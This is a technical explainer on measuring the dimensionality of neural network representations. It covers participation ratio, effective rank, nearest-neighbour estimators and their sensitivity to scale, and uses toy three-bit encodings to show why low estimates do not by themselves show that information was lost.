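# Telling collapsed representations from entangled ones with dimensionality estimates

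## Collapsed, shrunken and entangled encodings

Dimensionality estimates summarise how many independent directions a neural network uses to represent its inputs. Researchers use them to compare models, to follow a model through training, and mainly to diagnose *representation collapse*, a failure in which a network stops distinguishing between its inputs. A low estimate often accompanies collapse, but it also occurs with encodings that have lost no information, because a network can store information at a very small scale or encode several variables in one direction.

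### Activations, covariance and readouts

A neural network processes an input in layers of units called neurons. For each input, every neuron produces one number, its activation. A layer of 768 neurons turns a picture or a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, which is a point in a 768-dimensional space. The vectors for a thousand inputs, stacked as rows, form the layer's *representation matrix*, with one row per input and one column per neuron.

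The thousand points form a cloud, and dimensionality estimates describe its shape. Many of these estimates start from the *covariance matrix*. Its diagonal holds each neuron's variance across the inputs, and its other entries record how much each pair of neurons rises and falls together. One can use this matrix to compute a set of perpendicular directions through the cloud, called the principal directions. Each direction has an eigenvalue, which is the cloud's variance along it. A cigar-shaped cloud has one large eigenvalue and several small ones, while a round cloud has equal eigenvalues. The full list of eigenvalues is the *covariance spectrum*.

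The *rank* of the covariance matrix is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, so it counts every direction in which the points differ, however slightly. It is a poor summary of real activations because rounding errors alone can make an eigenvalue nonzero. Researchers therefore prefer graded counts. The example below uses the *participation ratio*, which equals *k* when *k* directions share the variance equally and drops towards 1 as a single direction comes to dominate (the next section gives the formula).

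Finding out what the activations represent requires a separate tool called a *readout*, or probe. This is a second model, usually small, that a researcher trains to predict some variable from a layer's activations while the network stays frozen. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the activations and, if the answer is yes or no, applies a cutoff. If a readout beats chance on new inputs, the layer carries information about the variable, but a readout can fail for more than one reason.

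### One set of bits, four encodings

Suppose a network receives eight inputs, one for each combination of three bits, b₁, b₂ and b₃. The bits are independent, so knowing two of them doesn't help you guess the third.

Encoding A gives each bit its own axis, so the eight inputs sit at the corners of a cube. Encoding B keeps the first two bits and drops the third, so the inputs sit at the four corners of a square, two on each. Encoding C also keeps the third bit but at one hundredth of the scale, so each corner of the square becomes a pair of points 0.01 apart. Encoding D puts all three bits on a single axis as the number 4b₁ + 2b₂ + b₃, so the inputs land on the whole numbers from 0 to 7.

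| Encoding | Stored values | Rank | Participation ratio | Best accuracy on b₃, no noise | Best accuracy on b₃, noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | b₁, b₂, b₃ | 3 | 3 | 100% | about 100% |
| B | b₁, b₂ | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| C | b₁, b₂, b₃/100 | 3 | about 2.0002 | 100% | about 54% |
| D | 4b₁ + 2b₂ + b₃ | 1 | 1 | 100% | about 100% |

A bit that is equally often 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25, so encoding A has three eigenvalues of 0.25 and B has two. In C the third eigenvalue is 0.25 × 0.01², or 0.000025, which raises the participation ratio from 2 to only about 2.0002. Anyone measuring a real network would dismiss a difference that small, but here it is the only sign in the participation ratio that C keeps the third bit and B has lost it. D has the lowest participation ratio of the four but loses no information. It gives each input a different number, and writing that number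 in binary recovers all three bits.

D is an *entangled encoding*, in which the information is present but mixed with other information, so that a simple readout of one variable fails or works poorly. On a single axis, a linear readout can make only one cut. A cut between 3 and 4 is enough for b₁. The best cut gets six of the eight inputs right for b₂, and five for b₃, which flips at every step along the axis. Trained networks have far more axes, and the form of mixing that gets the most attention there is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

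### Three claims under one word

Papers that report collapse make one of three claims, and some slide from one to another.

The strictest form of collapse is an exact loss of rank, where the points do not differ at all along some directions. *REFINE* (2026), a paper on representing trajectories, counts a representation as collapsed only if every input maps to the same constant vector, which leaves a readout nothing to distinguish inputs by. A less extreme loss of rank does not necessarily mean that information has been lost. B and D both have lower rank than A, but only B has lost a bit. Exact cases also seem to be uncommon. In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied control models that learn by predicting their own later representations, and observed that training more often ends in a concentrated spectrum, a vanishing scale or a worse readout than in a rank of exactly zero.

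*Spectral concentration* means that most of the variance lies in a few directions, the only one of these claims that a dimensionality estimate supports directly. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) measures it in image networks by adding up the shares of variance, largest first: the faster the running total climbs to 1, the more the network has collapsed. The paper also says that such collapse reduces the information in the representation. The running total does not establish this, though it may well be true of the paper's own networks, whose performance had dropped. *From Collapse to Stability* (2024), on models that predict clicks, goes further and treats a larger singular value of a weight matrix (a measure of how strongly the matrix stretches one direction) as more information in that dimension.

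Encoding C shows that variance can't be equated with information, since its third direction holds 0.005% of the variance but a third of the information. Something similar can occur in trained networks. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026), the first few principal components of vision features carried most of the variance on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, but later components could still contain signal useful for predicting the labels.

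*Loss of information* is the claim that matters to most people who use a network: the layer no longer distinguishes inputs that differ. From here on, *collapse* means this and nothing else. (*Neural collapse*, the highly symmetric arrangement of features and classifier weights that *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes in classifiers late in training, shares the word but is a separate subject.)

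Real collapse does happen. *Force without transmission* (2026) describes deep networks whose rank fell and whose prediction loss was 7.55 to 7.63 nats (units of information; lower is better). A model that uses only the frequency of each token scores 7.64. A healthy network trained on the same data scored 1.73 to 1.94 nats lower than the collapsed one. Almost no information about the preceding text reached the collapsed network's predictions, even if the network still held some.

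But low rank does not reliably indicate failure, even in simple settings. Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, tracked 4,084 small networks that learned to imitate a known linear map. Of the networks stuck with an effectively one-dimensional representation, 0.90% reached the target loss, compared with 40.96% of those whose rank stayed low but less extremely so, and 35.11% of those whose rank stayed high throughout. However, once Gowda and Mittal adjusted for depth, optimiser and other settings, the low-rank networks had lower odds of success than the high-rank ones.

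A high estimate can mislead just as badly. For one collapsed encoder, Sun and colleagues computed an effective rank (another graded count) of 69.4, higher than the roughly 53 reached by encoders trained with their successful method. But differences between inputs made up less than a millionth of the summed squares of the collapsed encoder's activations, so its effective rank reflected numerical noise.

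### The noise floor and the choice of readout

Language models almost never lose information about their prompts in exact arithmetic. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual architecture, a decoder-only transformer, gives different prompts different final states for all but a vanishingly small set of parameter values. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two prompts that shared a state. Judged only by whether different inputs get different states, encoding C is as good as A.

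If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every axis, the third bit in C becomes almost unreadable. Its two values are 0.01 apart, so the best threshold for a readout is halfway between them, 0.005 from each, which is a tenth of a standard deviation. The readout will be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In D, neighbouring values are 1 apart, so the nearest threshold is ten standard deviations away and errors almost never occur. The *noise floor* is the level of variation below which a difference in activations carries no usable signal. C's third bit is now below it, so C is in practice equivalent to B.

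D is resilient because its values span a wide range. If D is rescaled to the interval from 0 to 1, the range A gives each bit, its values lie one-seventh apart and the third bit is recovered correctly about 87% of the time.

In a working network, the noise may come from the sampling of inputs, the surrounding context, dropout (the random silencing of neurons during training), or finite numerical precision, which is the easiest source to study. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) uses the term "representational collapse" for what happens when the final states of certain pairs of distinct sequences get closer as the sequences lengthen, until the gap is smaller than floating-point numbers can express. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), von Strauss varied the precision in trained models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families. He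 found no collisions between prompts at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits raised the noise floor without changing the trained models, and it produced a modest number of collisions, concentrated in the deeper layers.

Even without noise, a readout can fail for several reasons. Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, split a readout's average log-loss into parts due to ambiguity in the input, loss in the representation, and mismatch between the representation and the readout. The input determines the third bit in all four encodings, so the first part is zero. The best readout's error in B is all representation loss, while a linear readout's error in D is all mismatch. In noisy C, the representation loses more than 99% of the bit. Santoso and colleagues illustrate mismatch with two random bits stored in swapped order. A readout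 that reads each bit from its original position performs at chance, although swapping the positions recovers both bits.

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, counts a variable as present when a fixed, simple readout recovers it above a threshold set in advance. She calls a result below the threshold a "decode null", which leaves open that another readout would succeed. A claim of collapse is therefore testable only if it specifies the noise level and the class of readouts that failed. For example, no linear readout fully recovers b₃ from encoding D, but a nonlinear one does.

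### Comparing two networks

Whether a network has lost information or stores the same information in another form usually becomes a question when someone trains two networks differently, for example with another objective or an extra penalty, and one has a lower dimensionality estimate.

Luo, Huang and Yao (2026), in *What kills v-prediction?*, compare image generators that start from a noisy picture and learn to predict either the clean picture or the difference between noise and picture. In the clean-picture network, the linear map that takes in the image settled at an effective rank of about 280 out of 768. The other network kept a broader spectrum but failed, scoring 149.07 against the clean-picture network's 40.39 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better. Treating low rank as damage would therefore have led to choosing the worse network. Luo and colleagues caution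 that reduced effective rank "does not itself imply exact information loss". The clean-picture network may still have discarded something, since linear readouts recovered less of the noisy input from its deeper layers. If so, it could tolerate the loss because the noisy input re-enters its calculation at the last step.

Nearly equal ranks also don't show that two encoders preserve content equally well. Santoso and colleagues trained one text encoder mainly to match internal vectors across clean and corrupted versions of a sentence, and another to predict the clean text. The encoders' averaged representations had almost identical ranks. Under strong corruption, a readout recovered the right content at 13.5% of positions from the first encoder and 98.8% from the second. A speech synthesiser trained on each frozen encoder got 99.22% of words wrong with the first and 21.54% with the second. Two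 different readouts failed on the first encoder, which makes real loss of content more likely but doesn't prove it. The two training recipes also differed in several ways at once.

Sun and colleagues remove some of that confusion by pairing networks that share a random seed and differ only in the software routine that computes attention. By their test, the changed network had a reliably lower effective rank in five of the ten pairs. The prediction loss of the ten changed networks had more than doubled, yet they succeeded at control tasks 31.92% of the time on average, compared with 32.02% for the reference networks.

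A wrong diagnosis causes problems in either direction. Someone who thinks recoverable information is gone may reject a sound model, or add a training penalty to widen a spectrum that was doing no harm. The same mistake can also put privacy at risk. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from one layer's activations if it has them for every position, so a low estimated dimension is not a good reason to treat leaked activations as harmless.

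Someone who mistakes lost information for entangled information will build ever larger readouts to look for something that is no longer there. Sun and colleagues point out that once an encoder has erased the differences between inputs, no deterministic later stage can restore them. Any repair has to change the encoder, and even that may not work. Sun and colleagues report that adding a loss term on the encoder can revive a nearly collapsed network. *Force without transmission* tested five variants of added loss on collapsed networks, and none recovered the rank in any of eight cases. After 4,000 more steps of training without an added loss, all eight networks were still below the threshold for recovery.

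## How the estimators are computed and how scale changes them

Two papers can report different quantities under the name "effective rank". Comparing such numbers, or treating a drop in one as damage, requires knowing the formula and which harmless changes to a layer would alter the result. Changes of scale matter most. Scaling up a single neuron's output can reduce some of these estimates from 100 to almost 1 while preserving every distinction between inputs.

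### Estimators that use the spectrum

A layer with n neurons has a covariance matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ. Dividing each eigenvalue λᵢ by the sum of all n eigenvalues gives pᵢ, the share of the variance along the corresponding eigenvector. These shares add up to 1, and several estimators treat them as probabilities.

The *participation ratio* is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = 1 / Σpᵢ².

If you pick a direction at random twice, each time with probability equal to its share, Σpᵢ² is the chance of getting the same direction both times. With k equal shares that chance is 1/k, so the ratio is k. Balduzzi (2026), in *Differential Functionalism*, traces the formula to condensed matter physics and a 1970 paper by Bell and Dean. Neuroscientists later used it to measure the dimension of neural activity.

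The *effective rank* replaces the sum of squares with an entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Roy and Vetterli introduced effective rank in *The Effective Rank* (2007) because they wanted a version of rank that could vary continuously, since a whole number is hard to minimise in small steps. They proved that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that it equals the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. In one of their examples, four variables form a ring, with correlation ρ between neighbours and ρ² between opposites. At ρ = 0.9 the correlation matrix still has rank 4, but their formula gives an effective rank of about 1.49.

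Roy and Vetterli defined effective rank using the singular values of any matrix, so the result depends on which matrix is used. The effective rank defined above uses the covariance matrix, whose singular values are its eigenvalues. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, instead apply the formula to the table of activations. If each neuron has mean zero over N inputs, the singular values of that table are √(Nλᵢ). RankMe therefore uses the square roots of the eigenvalues, which makes the shares more even, so it is at least as high as the effective rank of the same layer. With variance shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the effective rank is 2.83 and RankMe is 2.96. The gap can be far larger, as a later example shows. Garrido and colleagues also add a tiny constant to each share for numerical stability, and they advise against comparing RankMe across different training methods.

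The *stable rank* of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For centred activations this is Σλᵢ/λ₁, or 1/p₁, so it depends only on the top direction's share of the variance. Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi (2023) take it from numerical linear algebra, where a 2007 theorem by Rudelson and Vershynin uses it to bound how many rows one must sample to approximate a matrix. The 2023 paper also lists NESum, the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the largest one, which equals the stable rank when the activations are centred.

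Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, shows that these formulas are closely related. All of them come from the Rényi entropy, a generalised entropy with an adjustable order q, and have the form

(Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The expression gives the ordinary rank at q = 0, the effective rank as q approaches 1, the participation ratio at q = 2, and the stable rank as q goes to infinity. A larger q gives more weight to the largest shares, so for any one layer the stable rank never exceeds the participation ratio, which never exceeds the effective rank. The differences can be large even in well-behaved data. For 30 personality scores from 617,180 people, Del Giudice obtained 17.47 from the entropy formula, 10.78 from the participation ratio, and 4.44 from the stable-rank formula.

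A *threshold rank* counts directions up to a cutoff, which varies between papers. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) uses the smallest number of singular values that make up 99% of the sum of all singular values. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (Kang, Richards and Sabatini, 2026) counts the principal directions needed for 90% of the variance. Garrido and colleagues describe a third rule, from numerical computing, meant only to exclude rounding error. It multiplies the largest singular value by the length of the matrix's longer side and by about 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers, then counts the singular values above that product.

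### Four quantities called effective rank

At least four of these estimators are called "effective rank". Roy and Vetterli use the name for the entropy formula, Balduzzi for the participation ratio (of a matrix of sensitivities rather than activations), and Kumar and colleagues for their 99% threshold. Tsitsulin and colleagues report that the stable rank is also called "effective rank" and "intrinsic dimension of a matrix". The latter is unrelated to the intrinsic dimension of a curved surface.

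The formula usually shows which estimator was used. A logarithm indicates the entropy version, and a tolerance such as δ = 0.01 indicates a threshold. If the denominator contains a sum of squared eigenvalues, or of fourth powers of singular values, the quantity is the participation ratio. If it contains only the largest value, the quantity is the stable rank. For the entropy version, it also matters whether the shares come from eigenvalues or singular values, because that distinguishes the effective rank from RankMe. It also helps to know whether the mean was subtracted.

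Printed formulas contain errors, so it is worth checking that k equal singular values give an estimate of k. Tsitsulin and colleagues omit the exponential from RankMe, so their formula would return ln k, which can't exceed 7.7 for a layer of 2,048 neurons. They also omit a square from the numerator of the stable rank, so multiplying all activations by a constant would change its value. The threshold rule of Kumar and colleagues gives 99 for k = 100, which is correct because the rule stops at 99%.

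If a paper gives no formula, it may be impossible to tell how the estimate was computed. Whole-number estimates suggest a threshold, but little more can be inferred without the code.

*IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) measures how evenly a cloud of word vectors uses its space. Its seven-step procedure includes finding the principal components, normalising the vector of variances and measuring that vector's distance from a vector of ones. The steps simplify to (PR − 1)/(n − 1), where PR is the participation ratio and n is the number of dimensions in the space. IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio shifted and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the same factors distort both measures.

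### Estimators that use neighbouring points

Spectral estimates describe how far a cloud extends along straight lines, so a curved cloud can get a high value from very few underlying coordinates. For example, suppose a layer receives a single angle t, drawn evenly from the full circle, and its hundred neurons output cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, up to cos 50t and sin 50t. The neurons have equal variances and no correlations, so the participation ratio is 100. But every point lies on one closed curve, so the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point locally, is 1. A spectral estimate can also be lower than the intrinsic dimension, as in Del Giudice's drawing of a stretched solid ellipsoid with an effective rank of 1.5 and an intrinsic dimension of 3.

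Nearest-neighbour estimators estimate this local number. The simplest is *TwoNN*, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each point, it measures the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest. The method assumes that the points are scattered evenly over a flat patch of dimension d, out to distance r₂.

The derivation is short. Given r₂, exactly one point lies closer than that, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. In d dimensions, a ball's volume grows with the d-th power of its radius, so the chance that this point lies within a smaller distance r is (r/r₂)ᵈ. Now let μ be the ratio r₂/r₁. It exceeds some number m exactly when r₁ is below r₂/m, and therefore

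Pr(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ, for m ≥ 1.

The density of the points cancels, leaving d as the only parameter. Taking logarithms gives −ln Pr(μ > m) = d ln m, a line through the origin with slope d. Kang and colleagues estimate the slope by sorting the observed ratios, discarding the lowest and highest tenths, and fitting a line to the rest.

The formula also shows why high dimensions are hard to estimate. Half of all ratios lie below 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for d = 2, 1.07 for d = 10 and 1.007 for d = 100. The estimate for a high-dimensional cloud therefore depends on small differences between the ratios and 1.

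The *Levina–Bickel estimator*, published in 2004, uses more neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, write it for a point x and k neighbours as

d(x) = 1 / [average of ln(Tₖ/Tᵢ) for i = 1, …, k − 1],

where Tᵢ is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour. With k = 2 only ln(T₂/T₁) is left, which is the logarithm of TwoNN's ratio. Under the assumptions above, that logarithm averages 1/d, so inverting its mean over all points gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of d. It is better to average first and invert afterwards, because a single point whose two neighbours happen to be almost equally far away would otherwise contribute an enormous value. A larger k makes the estimate steadier, but the patch over which the points must scatter evenly grows with it.

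*Gride*, which Denti and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares the distances to neighbours further apart in the ordering, such as the second and fourth or the 32nd and 64th. The reasoning is the same as for TwoNN. Given the distance to the j-th neighbour, the j − 1 closer points are spread uniformly inside the ball of that radius, so the i-th distance divided by the j-th, raised to the power d, follows a beta distribution with parameters i and j − i. The estimate is the d that fits best. Comparing the first neighbour with the second gives TwoNN again, and using more distant neighbours shows whether the estimate depends on scale.

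Exact duplicates need care with all three methods. In encoding B, where pairs of inputs map to the same point, every nearest-neighbour distance is zero and the ratio is undefined. Analysts often remove duplicate points before they run the estimator, but if different inputs produced those duplicates, removing them deletes the direct evidence of collapse.

### Which changes alter which estimate

An estimate that changes under a harmless change of encoding can't by itself indicate a loss. The table lists six changes. "Same" means the value never changes, and "can change" means it generally does.

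| Change to the layer | Rank of the covariance matrix | Effective rank and participation ratio (covariance) | RankMe, stable rank and 99% threshold (raw activations) | Participation ratio (correlation matrix) | TwoNN, Levina–Bickel and Gride |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the axes | same | same | same | can change | same |
| One constant multiplies every activation | same | same | same | same | same |
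| Separate rescaling of each neuron | same | can change | can change | same | can change |
| Any invertible linear map | same | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Subtracting each neuron's mean | same | same | can change | same | same |
| Copying some of the neurons | same | can change | can change | can change | can change |

Roy and Vetterli noted that, of the elementary operations on a matrix, only swapping two rows or two columns preserves the effective rank in general. Multiplying a column by a constant or adding a multiple of one column to another can change it, even though both operations are easy to undo.

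The row on centring is easy to overlook because the published formulas for RankMe and the stable rank don't subtract the mean. Suppose a hundred independent neurons have mean zero and unit variance. Adding a constant 10 to one of them doesn't change the differences between inputs, but it gives the raw activations one large singular value that reflects only the offset. The stable rank falls from 100 to 1.98, and RankMe falls to about 88. Offsets of this kind are common in language models. Rudman and colleagues found entries from −32.36 to 198.19 in the mean vector of embeddings from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

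Copying a neuron also changes the weighting. If one of the hundred neurons has 99 exact copies, its direction has a hundred times the variance of any other, and the participation ratio drops to 3.9. Copying every neuron the same number of times doesn't change the participation ratio, since all the nonzero eigenvalues grow by the same factor.

An invertible linear map can change a neighbour-based estimate because it changes which points count as neighbours in a finite sample, but it preserves the true intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer point out that this dimension is preserved by a wider class of maps that stretch distances by bounded factors. Rudman and colleagues judged that the Levina–Bickel estimator failed their test because it did not decrease steadily towards its minimum as they increased the variance of one coordinate. That is a fault in a measure of how evenly variance is distributed,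 but an estimator of intrinsic dimension should not decrease in this test, since the number of coordinates stayed the same.

A measure that stays the same under every invertible linear map can't distinguish between two full-rank layers of the same size. *Whitening*, which rotates the cloud to its principal directions and rescales each of them to unit variance, is such a map whenever all eigenvalues are positive. It gives every full-rank cloud a flat spectrum, so the measure must assign the same value to all full-rank clouds of the same size, as the ordinary rank does. Any finer grading requires deciding that some differences of scale matter.

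### One stretched coordinate

Go back to the hundred independent coordinates with unit variance, and multiply one of them by 100. Its variance becomes 10,000, and the other 99 variances stay at 1. The participation ratio is now

(10,000 + 99)² / (10,000² + 99) ≈ 1.02.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100 | 100 |
| Directions for 99% of the summed singular values | 99 | 99 |
| Directions for 99% of the variance | 99 | 1 |
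| RankMe | 100 | 19.7 |
| Effective rank | 100 | 1.1 |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 1.02 |
| Stable rank | 100 | 1.01 |

The rescaling loses no information, because dividing the coordinate by 100 restores the original cloud and all the original values. Someone who saw only the participation ratio might still report that the layer had collapsed to one dimension.

By comparison, deleting one of the hundred coordinates lowers the participation ratio only from 100 to 99, and shrinking it to a hundredth of its size has almost the same effect. The participation ratio is therefore about a hundred times more sensitive to a coordinate growing than to one disappearing.

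If one direction holds a share p₁ of the variance, the participation ratio can't exceed 1/p₁², because Σpᵢ² is at least p₁². A direction with half the variance therefore limits the participation ratio to 4, however many other directions there are. The entropy formula for effective rank has no such limit. In a layer of 768 neurons with half the variance in one direction and the rest spread evenly, the participation ratio is about 4 and the effective rank is about 55. Trained language models do contain coordinates with outsized variance, so the choice of formula matters in practice.

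The rules in the two threshold rows both stop at 99%, and papers may call either one an effective rank. The first adds up singular values and the second adds up their squares, so after the stretch the first still gives 99 while the second gives 1.

### The same function at a different scale

A network can undergo this kind of stretch without any change in what it computes. Many networks use the *ReLU* activation function, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. For any positive constant a,

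ReLU(a·z) = a·ReLU(z).

Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of one neuron in a ReLU layer by 100 makes its activation 100 times larger on every input. Dividing its outgoing weights by 100 then restores the next layer's original inputs, so the network's output is the same as before for every possible input. But if the layer started out like the hundred coordinates above, its participation ratio falls from 100 to 1.02.

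Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different participation ratios in the same ReLU layer. If a layer has a neuron whose activation varies, we can bring the layer's ratio as close to 1 as we like by choosing the scaling constant. When we compare two trained networks, we can't tell from the ratio alone whether one discards more information or just puts its large weights in a different place.

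The argument holds only if the outgoing weights act directly on the activations. A normalisation step in between, which divides all the activations by a common measure of their size, would shrink the other 99 along with the stretched one. The argument also relies on an exact scaling property that smoother activation functions such as GELU lack. The rescaling also matters during training, because a penalty on large weights favours some splits between incoming and outgoing weights over others.

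Noise also breaks the equivalence. If every activation picks up an error of fixed size, shrinking a neuron's activation to a hundredth and making its outgoing weights a hundred times larger amplifies that error a hundredfold. The third bit in encoding C had the same problem. Rescaling that leaves the noiseless function unchanged can therefore still determine whether a signal survives noise.

### Remedies

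A common response is to remove the top direction, or the top few, and measure what remains. This works well in the stretched example, where the cloud has a participation ratio of 99 without its largest direction. But real spectra seldom have one obvious outlier. If the hundred eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100, the participation ratio is 16.5. It rises to 27.6 without the top direction, 35.3 without the top two and 49.2 without the top five. There is no natural stopping point, so an analyst can reach almost any conclusion by choosing how many directions to remove. The discarded directions may also hold the information of interest. Encoding D, for example, stores all three of its bits in a single direction, so removing that direction removes all three.

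Reporting several measures takes little extra work and gives more information than reporting one. A layer with a rank of 100, a RankMe of 19.7 and a participation ratio of 1.02 almost certainly has one dominant direction and a long, fairly even tail, whereas a layer where all three are near 1 has no such tail. A plot of the whole spectrum shows its shape more directly, and a list of each neuron's variance shows whether a single neuron accounts for the dominant direction. But the spectral measures all summarize the same eigenvalues, so agreement among them isn't independent confirmation.

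*Standardisation* removes differences in scale between neurons by dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation. Using the correlation matrix instead of the covariance matrix is equivalent, since the correlation matrix is the covariance matrix of standardised neurons. Del Giudice recommends correlations when the scales of the variables are arbitrary or impossible to compare, and asks researchers to decide case by case when differences in scale are meaningful. ReLU layers are a reason to use correlations, because the rescaling described above does not change them. With correlations, the estimate for the stretched example returns to 100.

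For standardised neurons the participation ratio also takes a simpler form. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to n, and their squares add up to the sum of all squared correlations, so

PR = n / (1 + (n − 1)c),

where c is the average squared correlation between two different neurons. The number is then a direct report on how correlated the neurons are. It drops quickly: in a layer of 768 neurons with a typical correlation of only 0.1, c is 0.01 and the participation ratio is about 89.

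However, standardisation works neuron by neuron, and a dominant direction need not line up with a neuron. If we rotate the stretched cloud so that its long axis runs equally through all hundred neurons, every neuron has a variance of 100.99, and any two have a correlation of about 0.99 in size. Standardising then divides every neuron by the same number, which leaves the participation ratio at 1.02. The standardised measure therefore gives 100 for the original cloud and 1.02 for the rotated one, although they have the same shape. Whitening would remove the stretch in both cases, but it gives 100 for any full-rank cloud across a hundred neurons.

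Standardisation causes a worse problem when some neurons hardly respond. Suppose ten of a hundred neurons carry independent signals with unit variance, and the other ninety carry only independent noise with standard deviation 0.001. The covariance matrix gives a participation ratio of 10, which is correct. Standardisation multiplies the noise by a thousand, giving it the same variance as the signals. The participation ratio rises to 100, so a layer in which most neurons are nearly inactive appears to use all its dimensions.

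Standardising a dead neuron, whose activation is zero on every input, causes a division by zero. Software may drop such neurons or add a small constant to the denominator, and the result depends on which it does. If a neuron is active on only one input in 10,000, its standardised activation on that input is about 100 standard deviations, no matter how weakly it fired. Standardisation therefore gives a rounding error the same weight as a rare feature that the network needs.

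Del Giudice describes how psychologists correct for a related problem, unreliable questionnaires. They divide each correlation by the square root of the product of the two variables' reliabilities, where reliability is the proportion of variance that isn't measurement error. A correlation of 0.30 between variables with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80 becomes 0.40. The method helps with moderately noisy variables, but a neuron that carries only noise has a reliability of zero, so correcting its correlations would require dividing by zero. A sounder rule is to standardise only the neurons whose variance exceeds a noise floor and leave out the rest. This requires estimating the noise floor from something other than the spectrum.

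The three-bit example shows that the spectrum can't distinguish a lost bit from one encoded with low variance. Suppose encoding B, which has lost the third bit, gains a third neuron that outputs pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. The neuron's variance is 0.000025, the same as that of the third neuron in encoding C, and in both encodings the third neuron is uncorrelated with the other two. The covariance matrices are therefore identical, so the participation ratio (2.0002 before standardisation and 3 after) and every other function of the eigenvalues are the same for both. Yet without further noise, the third bit can be read perfectly from C, while the modified B doesn't contain it. Telling them apart requires presenting the same inputs again to see whether the third neuron repeats its values, or training a readout to predict the bit.

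## Mathematical results on dimension and retained information

A layer that retains all the information in its input can have almost any covariance spectrum, and a perfectly flat spectrum is possible even when the layer has lost all information about the variable of interest. Both facts have short proofs. If the amount of noise in the activations is specified, the spectrum does constrain the retained information, but it gives only an upper bound.

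### Lossless encodings with almost any participation ratio

Take a layer of n neurons whose covariance matrix has only positive eigenvalues. Whitening gives the cloud unit variance in every direction. Now multiply one direction by √t, which gives it variance t. The participation ratio becomes

PR = (t + n − 1)² / (t² + n − 1).

At t = 1 the ratio is n. As t grows, the ratio falls continuously towards 1, taking every value in between. In a layer of 768 neurons, a participation ratio of 10 needs t ≈ 353, which means stretching one direction by a factor of about 19. The ratio never reaches 1, because that would require zero variance in every other direction.

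Whitening and stretching are both invertible linear maps, so their combination A is too, and multiplying the new activations by A⁻¹ restores the old ones. A linear readout with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw on the new activations gives the same output for every input as one with weights w on the old activations. This assumes exact arithmetic and no limit or penalty on large readout weights.

The participation ratio can also rise when information is lost. Removing the stretched coordinate from the earlier hundred-coordinate example raises the ratio to 99 and destroys any information in that coordinate.

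Encoding D is not unusual in keeping all three bits at a rank of 1. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) notes that a hidden layer, even a single neuron, almost always keeps all the information in a discrete input if its activation function never maps two numbers to the same value. The neuron takes a weighted sum w·x of its inputs, so two different inputs x and x′ give the same output only if w·(x − x′) = 0. The weights that satisfy this equation form a slice of weight space with zero volume. A finite dataset has finitely many pairs of inputs, so randomly drawn weights miss all of these slices with probability one.

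Nikolaou and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that language models almost never give two prompts the same final state. The squared distance between two prompts' final states is a *real-analytic* function of the model's parameters, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. They rule out the first possibility by constructing a parameter setting that gives the two prompts different final states. They then show that gradient descent can't move randomly initialised parameters onto the zero-volume set.

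Neither argument puts a lower limit on the distance between states. Among 100,000 prompts, the closest pair of last-position states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.129 in the middle layer.

### A flat spectrum with no information

Some training methods give an encoder two versions of the same sentence, called *views*, and reward it for giving both the same representation. A second term in the objective pushes the representations towards an *isotropic* Gaussian distribution, which has equal variance in every direction. This distribution has the highest participation ratio and effective rank possible for its number of dimensions. Santoso and colleagues prove that an encoder can satisfy both terms perfectly and still keep no information about the sentence.

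The construction takes four steps:

1. Choose a target C that varies, such as one of two equally likely word orders.
2. Draw D independent standard normal numbers, U, without regard to C.
3. Build two views. Each contains C, the same U, and some separate noise of its own.
4. Let the encoder output U and ignore everything else.

Each view determines C, so the input isn't ambiguous. The two representations are identical, and their distribution is exactly Gaussian with D equal eigenvalues. But U is independent of C, so no readout of any size can predict C better than guessing. With two equally likely word orders, any readout will be wrong half the time.

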